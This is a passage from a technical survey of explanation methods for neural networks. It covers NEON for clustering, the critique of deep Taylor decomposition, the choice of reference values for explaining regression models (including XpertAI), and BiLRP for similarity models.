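In the revision they made the comparison quantitative by measuring how well the heatmaps matched human-drawn outlines of objects in photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. They used four clusters per image, the average number of objects. NEON matched the outlines better than the most active neurons or positions did in every block. It also beat two versions of NetDissect, a method that had learned from labelled examples of visual concepts, except in the fifth block, where one version did better. The match was closest in the lower layers, which suggests that colour and texture indicate an object's extent better than the more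 abstract features in higher layers. This experiment measures a property of VGG-16 and of photographs. It cannot show that the heatmaps are faithful to the clustering, because even a faithful heatmap would match the outlines poorly if the clusters did not correspond to objects.

### Market states of the S&P 500

Wand and colleagues, who were not part of the group that developed the 2021 k-means rules, used them to find which correlations between industrial sectors distinguish their eight states of the stock market. Earlier researchers had compared the centroids by eye.

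Each explanation covers a single trading day, so the study had to summarise thousands of them. Averaging worked poorly because a few days had extreme relevances. The study instead counted how often each correlation was the most relevant one of the day within each market state. In most states, a few correlations accounted for most of the days, and a statistical search for the bend in the sorted counts set the cut-off for selecting them. The selected correlations were not simply the highest or lowest in a state's centroid, because the explanation depends on how a state differs from competing states.

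To check the selection, Wand and colleagues took the top correlation for each state, eight in all, and trained neural networks to predict the cluster from those eight alone. The networks reproduced 89.5 per cent of the k-means assignments on average. Networks trained on eight correlations drawn at random from the other 37 did noticeably worse. Energy and information technology each appeared in three of the eight top correlations.

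This is good evidence that the relevances identify informative features. It does not show that a simpler method would have chosen worse ones, because the only baseline that didn't use relevances was random selection. Correlations from consecutive days share 39 of their 40 trading days, so if the researchers split the days at random, the test data contained near-copies of the training data. That would inflate all the accuracies but should affect the comparison between them less. Wand and colleagues caution that the prominence of information technology may reflect the dot-com bubble, and they note that they excluded companies that went bankrupt or merged during the period.

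### The criticism of deep Taylor decomposition

Researchers have often cited deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) as a reason to trust LRP. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue that DTD does not justify that trust.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that the heatmaps of many propagation methods, including DTD and several LRP rules, did not depend on the parameters of a network's later layers. The positive-weight rule multiplies a chain of non-negative matrices. Their product quickly approaches a matrix of rank one, which maps every vector to a multiple of the same pattern, so the heatmap looks the same whichever class it is meant to explain.

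Sixt and Landgraf (2022) look for the cause in the theory. Networks whose neurons replace negative sums with zero are piecewise linear, and a first-order expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same linear piece as the input. Montavon and colleagues had hoped to make roots easier to find by expanding each layer separately, but Sixt and Landgraf prove that this does not enlarge the region in which a root is valid. They also computed the roots implied by common LRP rules for 1,000 inputs to a small random network, and checked whether the gradient at each root equalled the gradient at the input. Every rule produced some roots that failed this test, and for the $\gamma$-rule with $\gamma = 1$ only 39 per cent passed. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for a root to be valid, so the true figure may be lower.

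The choice of root is also a problem. If the root stays fixed when the input moves slightly, DTD reduces to the gradient times the difference between input and root, a much simpler method that it was meant to improve on. If the root moves with the input, its rate of movement affects the relevance of every layer below. DTD sets no limit on this rate, so one can justify any heatmap by constructing suitable roots.

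Sixt and Landgraf also re-examined an earlier evaluation, which had found that the positive-weight rule highlighted the right objects when a network answered questions about pictures of simple shapes. They trained a similar network and found that the heatmaps for correct and incorrect answers were almost identical, although a different question did change them. A heatmap can therefore mark the right object without showing what led to the answer.

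The consequences for cluster networks depend on the layer. Standard and kernel k-means have only one linear layer, and the midpoint rule uses signed contributions, so the explanations do not collapse to a single pattern. With two clusters, explaining one instead of the other reverses the sign of every contribution. The detection neurons are also linear everywhere, so the midpoint is a valid root.

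The justification is weaker for the pooling layer, because a soft minimum is smooth and has no linear pieces. Sixt and Landgraf show that repeated expansions of smooth functions involve derivatives of increasingly high order. The cluster rules omit these derivatives by treating the shares as constant.

The objection that DTD permits too much applies fully here. DTD allows both the origin and the midpoint, which gave feature 1 relevances of $-6.66$ and $6.66$, and offers no reason to prefer the midpoint. Montavon and colleagues also wanted relevances to be conserved and never negative, but the midpoint rule can produce negative ones. The better arguments for the midpoint come from outside DTD. It conserves the score, is unaffected by shifts of the data and agrees with the Shapley value for two clusters. Kauffmann and colleagues had already presented these arguments in 2021, so their rules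 for standard k-means do not need DTD.

Deep clustering is more exposed to this problem because the relevance has to pass through many layers of VGG-16. The eight heatmaps per image look different, but they would differ even if the layers below always produced the same local pattern, because each cluster covers different positions on the activation grid. Sixt and Landgraf raise the same concern about LRP with positive-weight rules in convolutional layers. The small values of $\gamma$ should reduce the problem, and one could test this by swapping the centroids of two clusters while keeping the positions fixed.

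The developers of DTD do not seem to have published a direct reply. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), whose authors include LRP researchers, criticises tests that randomise a network from the top layer down. It challenges one way of demonstrating the symptom but does not address the argument about roots. Later work has largely continued as before. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) treats the root point as a design choice, and so accepts the freedom that Sixt and Landgraf object to. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) still describe DTD as the mathematical justification of LRP, but they also propose a different foundation. They define relevance for paths through the network so that the relevances of separate paths add up and the total is one, which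 makes relevances comparable between layers. The framework accommodates any propagation rule that conserves relevance, so it does not settle which rule to use.

### Explaining clusters without rewriting the model

Some alternatives explain the cluster score directly. Occlusion needs only the model's output, but it must evaluate the model once per feature, and it did poorly in the 2021 benchmark, where removing one feature rarely changed an assignment. Integrated Gradients needs a differentiable score. Kauffmann and colleagues gave it the score $f_c$ from the rewritten model, so their comparison does not separate the contributions of rewriting and propagation to NEON's advantage. Later work on support vector machines does. With ten integration steps, Integrated Gradients takes about ten times as much computation as NEON for standard k-means. For kernel k-means, NEON takes more computation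 than Integrated Gradients above roughly ten support vectors per cluster, because the number of support vector pairs grows quadratically.

Another option is to train a classifier on the cluster labels and explain the classifier. This works for any clustering method and allows any explanation technique for classifiers, but it requires training a second model, whose features can differ greatly from the clustering model's. In the market study, a network that used only eight correlations reproduced nine tenths of the k-means assignments, while k-means used all 45. An accurate explanation of that network would assign no relevance to the other 37, even on days when they determined the k-means assignment.

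Decision trees replace the explanation with a readable rule. Dasgupta, Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian (2020) studied trees with one leaf per cluster, in which every branch compares a single feature with a threshold. They gave an algorithm whose k-means objective, the sum of squared distances to the centres, is at most of the order of $k^2$ times the optimum for $k$ clusters, whatever the number of features. For the three centroids of the example, a tree could assign inputs with $x_1 > 2$ to the second cluster and divide the rest at $x_2 = 3$. The input $(1,1)$ then belongs to the first cluster because $x_1 \le 2$ and $x_2 \le 3$, which is easier to understand than relevances of 6.66 and 1.34. But the tree assigns the input $(3,5)$ to the second cluster, whereas k-means assigns it to the third, whose centroid is much closer. Someone who can still choose the clustering may well prefer the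 tree, but it is less useful for explaining assignments that a k-means model has already made.

For deep models, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) proposed a method that requires neither labels nor clusters. An encoder $g$ maps an input $x$ to a list of activations $g(x)$. They define the score of any input $x'$ as the inner product $g(x)^\top g(x')$, hold $g(x)$ fixed, and apply an ordinary attribution method to this score at $x' = x$. The result shows which features matter for the representation as a whole, and computing it takes as much compute as the attribution method. It does not show why the input belongs to one cluster and not another, because the score does not include a competing centroid. Two clusters can share most of the features that dominate a representation, and these features would cancel in the difference that NEON explains.

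Counterfactual methods such as ExDBSCAN find a change that would move the point to another cluster, rather than dividing a score among the features. For standard k-means, the smallest such change follows from the geometry. At $(1,1)$, it is an increase of $x_1$ by 1, which takes the point to the boundary with the second cluster. Feature 2 stays the same, although NEON gives it a sixth of the relevance.

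## Regression and the choice of a reference value (2021 onwards)

Classifiers and cluster networks have a score of zero on a boundary, but a regression model has no such natural zero. Letzgus and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanation methods built for classifiers need to change for regression, both for this reason and because a predicted price, age or energy has a unit.

### Units and reference values

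A classifier's score is an abstract number, so most users only look at which features rank highest. When a model predicts a price in dollars and the attributions sum to that price, each feature receives a dollar amount that a seller can act on, so the size of the attributions matters as much as their order. Letzgus and colleagues therefore advise against converting a numerical target into classes or ranks before training, because this discards the unit.

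Without a boundary, someone has to choose what to compare the prediction with. The owner of an item valued at 1,200 dollars may want to know why it is worth more than its usual 1,000 dollars, which is a different question from why it is worth more than nothing. The usual price is the reference value $\tilde{y}$, and the function to explain is

$$g(x) = f(x) - \tilde{y}$$

Letzgus and colleagues reject the alternative of explaining a classifier that decides whether the price is above 1,000, because many functions share the same decision boundary. If $P$ is the price, then $P$, $P^2/1000$ and $1000 + \tanh(P-1000)$ all cross 1,000 at $P = 1000$, but at $P = 1100$ they exceed it by 100, 210 and 1 respectively, and only an attribution of $P$ itself would be in dollars.

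### An auction with a base price

The main example is an auction in which the highest bid sets the selling price. Two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, and the seller has a base price of 1,000. Relative to zero, both bidders contribute to the selling price, with Shapley values of 650 and 450. Relative to 1,000, the whole difference of 100 should be attributed to the first bidder, because the second would not have bought the item even at the base price.

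Removal and gradient methods need a root point of $g$, and shifting a function changes its roots. In the auction, every pair of bids with a maximum of 1,000 is a root. Integrated Gradients gives the two bidders 100 and 0 from the root $(1000, 900)$, but 133 and −33 from the root $(900, 1000)$. Averaging over many roots reduces this arbitrariness at the price of more computation. Another option is to clip the function at zero:

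$$g^+(x) = \max(0, f(x) - \tilde{y})$$

If $\tilde{y}$ lies between zero and the prediction, every root of $f$ is also a root of $g^+$. With absent bids set to zero, the Shapley values of the clipped auction function are 100 and 0, which is correct.

LRP needs no root point, but subtracting the reference value hardly changes its explanation. In the three-neuron network for the maximum, the neuron for the sum of the bids has an activation of 2,000, and the active neuron for their difference has an activation of 200. The output weights of one half turn these into contributions of 1,000 and 100. Subtracting the reference value only adds a bias of −1,000 to the output neuron. If the bias absorbs relevance, the two hidden neurons still receive 1,000 and 100. If LRP ignores the bias, they receive 91 and 9, which are in the same proportion. In both cases the explanation still mostly describes why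 the price is above zero. Changing the explanation requires altering the layers below the output.

### Retraining the network

One solution is to train a second network $\hat{g}$, with parameters $\theta$, to predict the shifted function directly. Its loss counts only training points whose shifted values lie in a band from $\tau^-$ to $\tau^+$:

$$\mathcal{E}(\theta) = \sum_{n=1}^N \big(\hat{g}(x_n;\theta) - g(x_n)\big)^2 \cdot 1_{\{\tau^- \le g(x_n) \le \tau^+\}}$$

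The last factor is 1 inside the band and 0 outside it. Training could reduce this loss by shifting the top bias without changing the explanation, so Letzgus and colleagues freeze that bias. They recommend starting from the original weights and training until the new network is as accurate as the original.

Retraining works for any architecture, but it requires suitable training data and a new run for every reference value. It can also change which features the model relies on. With too little data, the new network may acquire a Clever Hans effect that the original did not have, or it may lose one that the original had, in which case the explanation would hide a fault in the model actually in use.

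### Restructuring the last layers

The alternative, restructuring, rewrites the end of the network without training. Letzgus and colleagues call it only "remotely related" to neuralization, which starts from models that are not neural networks. Both methods leave the function unchanged and give LRP a more suitable set of neurons. Restructuring requires a final linear layer on top of a layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative sums with zero, so it cannot be applied to models without layers, such as kernel ridge regression.

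The first step replaces the reference value with a list of reference activations $\tilde{a}$. If the output is $\sum_j a_j w_j + b$, and if $\sum_j \tilde{a}_j w_j = \tilde{y}$, then

$$f(x) - \tilde{y} = \sum_j (a_j - \tilde{a}_j)\, w_j + b$$

Many lists satisfy the condition. Letzgus and colleagues use a "flooding" strategy, which lowers all activations by the same amount $t$ but never below zero:

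$$\tilde{a}_j = \max(0, a_j - t)$$

The amount $t$ is chosen so that the reference activations produce $\tilde{y}$. For a prediction above the reference value, the part of an activation that remains to be explained is $a_j - \tilde{a}_j = \min(a_j, t)$, so flooding in effect caps every activation at $t$. Large activations are assumed to represent coarse effects, such as the general price level, and small ones the fine differences that matter near the reference value.

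In the auction, $t = 100$. Subtracting the reference activations, 1,900 for the sum and 100 for the difference, leaves 100 for each neuron. With output weights of one half, each neuron supplies 50 of the 100 to be explained. Restructuring therefore raises the difference neuron's share from 9 per cent (100 of 1,100) to 50 per cent.

The second step makes the shifted neurons suitable for LRP, which has no standard rule for a neuron that subtracts a constant after its ReLU. With $\rho(z) = \max(0, z)$ and a non-negative $\tilde{a}_j$, the following identity holds for every $z_j$:

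$$\rho(z_j) - \tilde{a}_j = \rho(z_j - \tilde{a}_j) + \rho(-z_j) - \rho(-z_j + \tilde{a}_j)$$

The right-hand side consists of three ordinary ReLUs. For the sum neuron, $z_j = 2000$ and $\tilde{a}_j = 1900$, so the first ReLU outputs 100 and the others output zero. If $z_j$ were 1500, the third would output 400, which is subtracted to give −400. If $z_j$ were −50, the second and third would output 50 and 1950, which gives −1900. One therefore replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with three copies, multiplies their incoming weights by 1, −1 and −1 and their outgoing weights by 1, 1 and −1, and adjusts the biases. The resulting network computes $g$ exactly for every input, but the reference activations depend on the input being explained, so each explanation uses its own version of the network.

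The positive-weight rule in the layer below splits the sum neuron's 50 into 27.5 and 22.5 and assigns all of the difference neuron's 50 to the first bidder. In total, the bidders receive 77.5 and 22.5. This improves on rescaling the original explanation but falls short of the intended 100 and 0.

The remaining error comes from flooding. Other reference activations also produce 1,000, and they lead to different explanations:

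| Reference activations (sum, difference) | Sum neuron | Difference neuron | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: 1,818 and 182 | 91 | 9 | 59 | 41 |
| Flooding: 1,900 and 100 | 50 | 50 | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| From the sum neuron only: 2,000 and 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

All three are exact rewritings of the same function for the same reference value, so the equivalence of two networks does not determine how to divide a prediction. Flooding is a heuristic for choosing among the three rewritings.

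The heuristic also depends on how the network stores the coarse effect. Suppose ten neurons with an activation of 200 each replaced the single sum neuron. Flooding would then lower all the activations equally, and the difference neuron would again supply only 9 of the 100. Letzgus and colleagues suspected that their larger networks spread the effect across neurons in this way, because restructuring had a greater advantage over simple rescaling when they used only 20 hidden neurons.

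### Comparison with Shapley values

Letzgus and colleagues tested both methods on five datasets with 4 to 13 features, few enough to compute exact Shapley values for the clipped function. Three of the datasets, "max", "linear" and "Friedman", are synthetic, and the other two contain records of diabetes patients and Boston housing values. The target in "max" is the largest of eight random numbers. The model was a network with 256 hidden neurons.

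The error measure was the mean squared difference from the Shapley values, divided by the error of random scores with the correct sum. Unlike pixel-flipping, this takes the size of each relevance into account. Letzgus and colleagues used three reference values, placed a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from the prediction at an all-zero input to the highest prediction. The errors at the middle one were:

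| Dataset | Rescaled LRP | Retraining | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Linear | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Friedman | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Diabetes | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Boston | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Across all datasets and reference values, restructuring reduced the error by more than 22 per cent compared with rescaling, and retraining reduced it by 17 per cent. The gain from restructuring ranged from 15 per cent on the max dataset to 34 per cent on the Friedman dataset. Another baseline, which subtracts an equal part of the reference value from every feature, usually did worse than random scores.

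The improvement is consistent but moderate, and the ranking of the two new methods is less clear than it looks from the averages, since retraining had the lower error in 6 of the 15 cases. The Shapley values also depend on the choice of clipping and of an all-zero input to represent absent features. The clipping works only for reference values between zero and the prediction, so the benchmark contains no predictions below the reference value.

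### Ages and molecules

The first application was to a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph. Letzgus and colleagues restructured its last layers for reference ages of 10, 40 and 80. For a 96-year-old, the evidence of being older than 10 covered nearly the whole face, while the evidence of being older than 80 was mainly around the eyes. For a 50-year-old, no features were strongly positive or negative relative to the reference age of 40. For a baby in a hat, the hat became more important as the reference age increased. Letzgus and colleagues suggest this may be because it resembles white hair.

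Three photographs are too few to establish how reliable such readings are. For predictions below the reference age, the experiment used a modified flooding rule. This rule lowers activations with negative output weights and raises those with positive weights a quarter as fast, but the paper doesn't derive this ratio. The convolutional layers used a positive-weight rule, although Sixt and colleagues had found that such rules can make heatmaps insensitive to a network's later layers. Restructuring changes only those later layers. The heatmaps did change with the reference age, so they were at least partly sensitive to them.

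The second application used SchNet, a neural network that predicts the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms. With a reference value of zero, LRP assigned most of the energy to the atoms themselves, which obscured the bonds. Letzgus and colleagues then retrained SchNet to predict energy relative to the mean energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds. After retraining, the double bond and the aromatic ring stood out in a heatmap of paracetamol, while single bonds received little of the energy. On average across 100 random molecules, both the original and the retrained network assigned more energy to bonds of higher order, as chemistry predicts, so the new reference value mainly made an existing pattern easier to see.

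A further test stretched one carbon–oxygen bond by 0.4 ångströms. Only the retrained network's heatmap clearly showed where the change was. But the original network predicted an energy loss of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one a loss of 2.46, so the two heatmaps explain noticeably different predictions. The networks' average errors on the dataset were similar, at 0.017 and 0.015, but the dataset contains only relaxed molecules, and similar accuracy on those did not ensure similar predictions for a stretched one.

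### XpertAI and ranges of the output

Retraining and restructuring both start from a single reference value. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024), in *XpertAI*, instead divide the output into bands of width $\tau$. Each band has a "range expert", which measures how much of the prediction $y$ falls within it:

$$z_m = \min(\max(y - m\tau, 0), \tau), \qquad m = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

For non-negative predictions the experts add up to $y$. With bands 500 wide, the auction price of 1,100 becomes 500, 500 and 100. One can then explain each expert separately, here with Shapley values:

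| Band | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 500 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| 1,000 to 1,500 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All | 650 | 450 | 1,100 |

The second bidder's part shrinks from band to band. The last band gives the same result as the clipped function with a reference value of 1,000. A user can also explain any weighted sum of the experts, $q = \sum_m w_m z_m$. If the attribution method is linear in the output, the explanation of $q$ is the same weighted sum of the rows, so the same rows can be reused for different weights. If every row conserves its expert's value, the combined explanation conserves $q$.

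Occlusion and Integrated Gradients can use the experts directly, but LRP cannot, because all the experts depend on the hidden layer through the single number $y$ and LRP would divide each expert's relevance in the same proportions. Letzgus and colleagues therefore train a surrogate for the top of the network with a separate output for each expert. Each output has to match its expert's value inside a band, but outside the band it only has to be on the correct side. During training they randomly switch off hidden activations so that the surrogate learns to respond to missing features as the original does. Training a surrogate brings back the risks of retraining. They mention in their conclusion that formally equivalent networks could replace the surrogate, which would bring the method closer to neuralization.

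Letzgus describes XpertAI as an extension of retraining and restructuring in the abstract of the thesis *XAI for understanding deep neural networks in regression* (2024). The XpertAI paper won the best paper award at the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence in July 2025, according to *XAI 2025* (2025), an announcement by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where the three researchers work.

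One of its case studies examined what distinguishes excellent red wines, the top 1.5 per cent of a model's output range, from worse ones. With ordinary Integrated Gradients, price was by far the most important feature. The range experts showed that price mainly distinguished excellent wines from poor ones and hardly distinguished them from good ones. In a study of age estimation, the ordinary explanation showed the mouth area as evidence for a high age, but the explanation specific to the top age band showed it as evidence against one. To check this, the researchers took faces with a predicted age above 77 and covered the mouth with that of an average, younger face. The predicted age often rose, which supports the band-specific explanation.

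A broader test used a variant of pixel-flipping that measures the area between the output curve and a straight line, and replaced the removed features with those of data points near the reference value. With three experts, LRP improved by 51 per cent on images of digits, 20 per cent on wine and 13 per cent on Friedman, but by less than 4 per cent on diabetes and Californian housing data. Integrated Gradients improved by 2 to 11 per cent. On the digits, where LRP gained most, it rose from 0.40 to 0.56 but still scored well below Integrated Gradients without experts, at 0.93. Nine experts raised LRP to 0.78, but Integrated Gradients without experts then reached 1.32.

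The replacement values affect such comparisons. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that even for a linear model, replacing removed features with zeros favours different attribution methods than replacing them with random noise. The XpertAI test draws its replacements from the same output range that its explanations use as context. This suits a question about that range, but part of the improvement may come from asking the same question in the explanation and the test.

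### Who should choose the reference

Letzgus and colleagues leave the choice of the reference value $\tilde{y}$ to the user, since only the user knows which comparison matters. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) explains a patient's predicted risk relative to an average healthy patient. For business figures, *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) offers a choice between a fixed earlier period, such as the previous month, and an average over many reference points. The average is safer when a single month is unusual.

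*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) recounts a climate experiment that shows how much the choice of reference value can change an explanation. Mamalakis and co-workers used a network that predicts the global mean temperature from a map, and explained its output relative to three references. All three explanations are defensible, but they answer different questions. Relative to a map of zeros, the explanation covered the tropics and subtropics, because it had to account for the full difference between 0 °C and 15.4 °C. Relative to the average for 1850 to 1880, it highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans, which had warmed. Relative to a prediction for 2025, only 0.3 °C warmer than the year under study, the attributions were small.

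These references were complete inputs, which specify more than an output value. The difference matters in practice in wind energy. Letzgus and Müller (2023), in *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve models*, trained a network to predict a turbine's power from the wind speed, the air density, the turbulence and the angle between the turbine and the wind. They added artificial misalignment to real data, so they knew how much power the turbine lost to each error in the angle. They then computed Shapley values for one network with three reference points. An all-zero input and the average of the training data both gave the wrong amounts. The third reference point combined an angle of zero with the air density and turbulence typical at the measured wind speed, and its attributions were much closer to the true losses.

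With this reference, the explanations separated faults from weather. In February, the turbine once produced about 40 kilowatts more than expected from its standard power curve, but the attributions showed substantial misalignment that favourable air conditions had masked. In September, it once produced about 100 kilowatts less because of unfavourable conditions, with no technical problem. Someone who looked only at total output would have inspected the turbine in September instead of February. These results are stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap because the true losses were known. However, they cover only one kind of fault, and the successful reference relied on prior knowledge that a healthy turbine faces the wind.

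A user could also choose a reference value to get the answer they want. In the auction, the second bidder's share of the clipped Shapley explanation is 41 per cent relative to zero, 33 per cent relative to 500, and nothing relative to 900 or more, so a seller who wants to credit that bidder can choose a low reference value. Anyone who knows the prediction can work out which value was used by adding up the relevances, because a conserving explanation sums to $f(x) - \tilde{y}$. They cannot work out the reference activations or the reference point from the sum, and these can change the first bidder's score from 59 to 100 even when the reference value is fixed at 1,000. Anyone presenting an explanation therefore needs to state both the reference value and how the method implements it.

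A method without an explicit reference still has an implicit one, so users cannot avoid a reference by declining to choose one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which proposes a checklist for reporting explanations, makes this point about every method that divides a prediction into a sum. Higgs and colleagues add that choosing a propagation rule in LRP also means choosing a reference, because each rule implies a root point at every neuron.

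They measured the consequences on the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic three-variable model of convection. They trained a network to forecast its state and derived reference explanations from the system's equations, using separate formulas for sensitivity analysis, methods with an implicit reference value and methods with an explicit one. Except for the positive-only LRP rule, the methods' attribution magnitudes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the formula for their own family and at 0.19 to 0.33 with the formulas for other families. Gradient × Input correlated at 0.95 with two LRP rules that keep negative contributions, but at 0.68 with the positive-only rule. That rule suits finding evidence for a class, but in regression it can distort the balance between effects that raise a prediction and those that lower it.

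The network's explanations also agreed least with the physics in the stable regions, where its forecasts were most accurate. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can predict accurately without having learned the right sensitivities, and its attributions can then be physically wrong. Higgs and colleagues could show this only because they knew the equations exactly, which is not possible for a full weather model. They recommend deriving the reference value from the scientific question and reporting it with every attribution.

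Other recent work explains regression without dividing the prediction into shares. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) extends a probabilistic framework, previously limited to classification, to continuous outputs using linear functions of a few features. None of these methods explains how certain a prediction is. Letzgus and colleagues left that question open in 2021, and one later approach addresses it by attributing the variance of a group of regressors.

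## Explaining similarity, uncertainty and distances between datasets (2020 onwards)

From 2020, members of the Berlin group also worked on explaining the similarity of two inputs, the disagreement within a group of models, and the distance between two datasets. Only the method for dataset distances rewrites a model as a neural network. The other two methods start from ordinary neural networks. They extend the propagation because similarity and disagreement are sums of products, which are hard to divide among individual features.

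### Similarity and pairs of features

Many search systems pass two inputs $x$ and $x'$ through the same network $\phi$, which turns each into a list of $h$ numbers called its representation. The similarity is the dot product of the two lists:

$$y(x,x') = \sum_{m=1}^h \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$$

Suppose each text is represented by a single number, the total count of the words "car" and "automobile". A text that contains only "car" and one that contains only "automobile" then have a similarity of 1. Removing either word brings it to 0, so the similarity comes from the two words together.

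Every linear representation $\phi(x) = Wx$ behaves in this way. If $w_i$ is the column of $W$ that belongs to feature $i$, multiplying out the dot product gives

$$y(x,x') = \sum_{i,i'} (w_i^\top w_{i'})\, x_i\, x'_{i'}$$

Each term contains one feature from each input. In *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) therefore assign relevance to pairs of features. Their method, BiLRP, does this for deep networks.

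### Deriving BiLRP

BiLRP applies deep Taylor decomposition to two neurons at once, neuron $k$ in the branch for the first input and neuron $k'$ in the branch for the second. It assumes that their joint relevance is the product of their activations times a constant:

$$R_{kk'} = c_{kk'}\,\max\Big(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk}\Big)\,\max\Big(0, \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k'}\Big)$$

While both neurons are active, this is a product of two linear functions. The expansion starts from a point where both are about to switch off, so both sums are zero. The constant term of the expansion is then zero. So are the first-order terms, because each still contains one of the two sums. Only the second-order terms remain, one for each pair of inputs $(j, j')$. As with a single neuron, conservation fixes the unknown distance to the root, and the rule becomes

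$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{k,k'} \frac{a_j\,\rho(w_{jk})}{\sum_{l} a_{l}\,\rho(w_{lk})}\cdot\frac{a_{j'}\,\rho(w_{j'k'})}{\sum_{l'} a_{l'}\,\rho(w_{l'k'})}\; R_{kk'}$$

with $\rho(w) = w + \gamma w^+$. A larger $\gamma$ favours positive weights, as in the rule for deep clustering.

Applied directly, this rule needs a number for every pair of neurons in every layer. But each fraction depends on only one of the two inputs, and the dot product at the top multiplies only components with the same index $m$. The relevance therefore starts as a sum of $h$ products, and each factor can pass down its own branch by ordinary LRP:

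$$R_{ii'} = \sum_{m=1}^h \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x)_i \cdot \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x')_{i'}$$

To compute the relevances, one explains each component of each representation separately, which takes $2h$ backward passes, and then multiplies and adds the results. Eberle and colleagues prove that this gives the same result as the layer-by-layer rule and that the relevances add up to the similarity if the network has no biases. They again treat $c_{kk'}$ as constant and choose the root themselves, so Sixt and Landgraf's objections to deep Taylor decomposition also apply.

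### Two features by hand

Take a representation with two components,

$$\phi_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = \max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$$

and the inputs $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Their representations are $(3,3)$ and $(2,1)$, so the similarity is $6 + 3 = 9$.

With the basic rule, $\gamma = 0$, LRP splits $\phi_1$ into 2 and 1 for the first input and 1 and 1 for the second. It splits $\phi_2$ into 4 and −1 for the first input and 2 and −1 for the second. For the pair $(x_1, x'_1)$, the products $2 \times 1$ and $4 \times 2$ add up to 10. If only positive weights count, $\phi_2$ splits into 3 and 0 for the first input and 1 and 0 for the second.

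| Pair | Basic rule | Positive weights only |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x'_1$ | 10 | 5 |
| $x_1$ and $x'_2$ | −2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ and $x'_1$ | −1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ and $x'_2$ | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 9 | 9 |

Signs are harder to interpret for pairs than for single features. The features $x_2$ and $x'_2$ both inhibit $\phi_2$. Because the product of their two negative scores is positive, $\phi_2$ contributes half of their relevance under the basic rule. Yet setting both features to zero would raise the similarity from 9 to 10.

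### Digits and astronomical tables

Eberle and colleagues first tested BiLRP on a task where they knew the right answer. They trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences until it made almost no errors, then compared each explanation with the true matches. The basic rule, the counterpart of Gradient × Input for pairs, found most matches but also produced spurious negative scores. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.09 removed many of these scores and brought the explanation closer to the true matches. They appear to have chosen this value on the same task, which favours BiLRP.

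In image models, BiLRP exposed similarities that rested on irrelevant objects, a problem taken up later.

The most developed application is to astronomical tables in early printed textbooks. Few historians can judge whether two such tables contain the same knowledge, so there are hardly any labels to train on. The researchers therefore built a network that needs labels only for single digits. Its trained layers mark where each digit occurs on a page. Fixed pooling layers then take the minimum of two neighbouring digit maps, which is large only where both digits are present. They take the maximum of this over several spacings and sum the result over the page. The output has 100 numbers, one for each two-digit sequence from 00 to 99, and barely depends on the table's layout.

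They compared this network with VGG-16 by explaining one pair of matching tables. Their network matched the digits, while VGG-16 did not distinguish different digits and also matched the table borders. They argue that this pair was enough to show which model was better. The pair does show that VGG-16 used the wrong features there, but not how often either model fails.

*Historical insights at scale* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2024) provided stronger evidence by applying the approach to 359 editions printed between 1472 and 1650. About 10,000 of their 76,000 pages contain numerical tables. On tables that experts had identified as identical, clusters based on the two-digit counts reached a purity of 90 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for single digits and 64 per cent for VGG-16. The variety of tables in print fell between 1540 and 1560, and the researchers traced the drop to editions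 by the French royal mathematician Oronce Finé. They drew this historical finding from the clusters and used BiLRP only to check that similarities were based on the numbers.

### Sentences and captions

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, multiply activations by attention weights that also depend on the input, which breaks conservation. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) restores conservation, except for the biases, by treating the attention weights and normalisation factors as constants in the backward pass. The explanation then covers what passes through the attention weights but not why the weights have their values.

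To test this, they trained the language model BERT to count the nouns that two sentences share. BiLRP's explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to the true matches (1 would be perfect), against 0.62 for the basic rule without the corrections for transformers and 0.67 for a direct comparison of the word representations. BiLRP also did best in a version of pixel-flipping on real sentences, but that test first added up the relevances over one of the sentences, so it did not measure whether the pairs were right.

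The explanations suggest that models not specifically trained for similarity often just match identical words. On biomedical sentences, BERT relied on pairs such as "leukemia" and "leukemia". This works when two sentences mean the same thing but can mislead when sentences with different meanings share terms. The models did make larger errors on dissimilar sentences. A multilingual version of BERT agreed much less with human judgements when one sentence was English and the other German. In those pairs, matching nouns and verbs contributed less than in English-only pairs.

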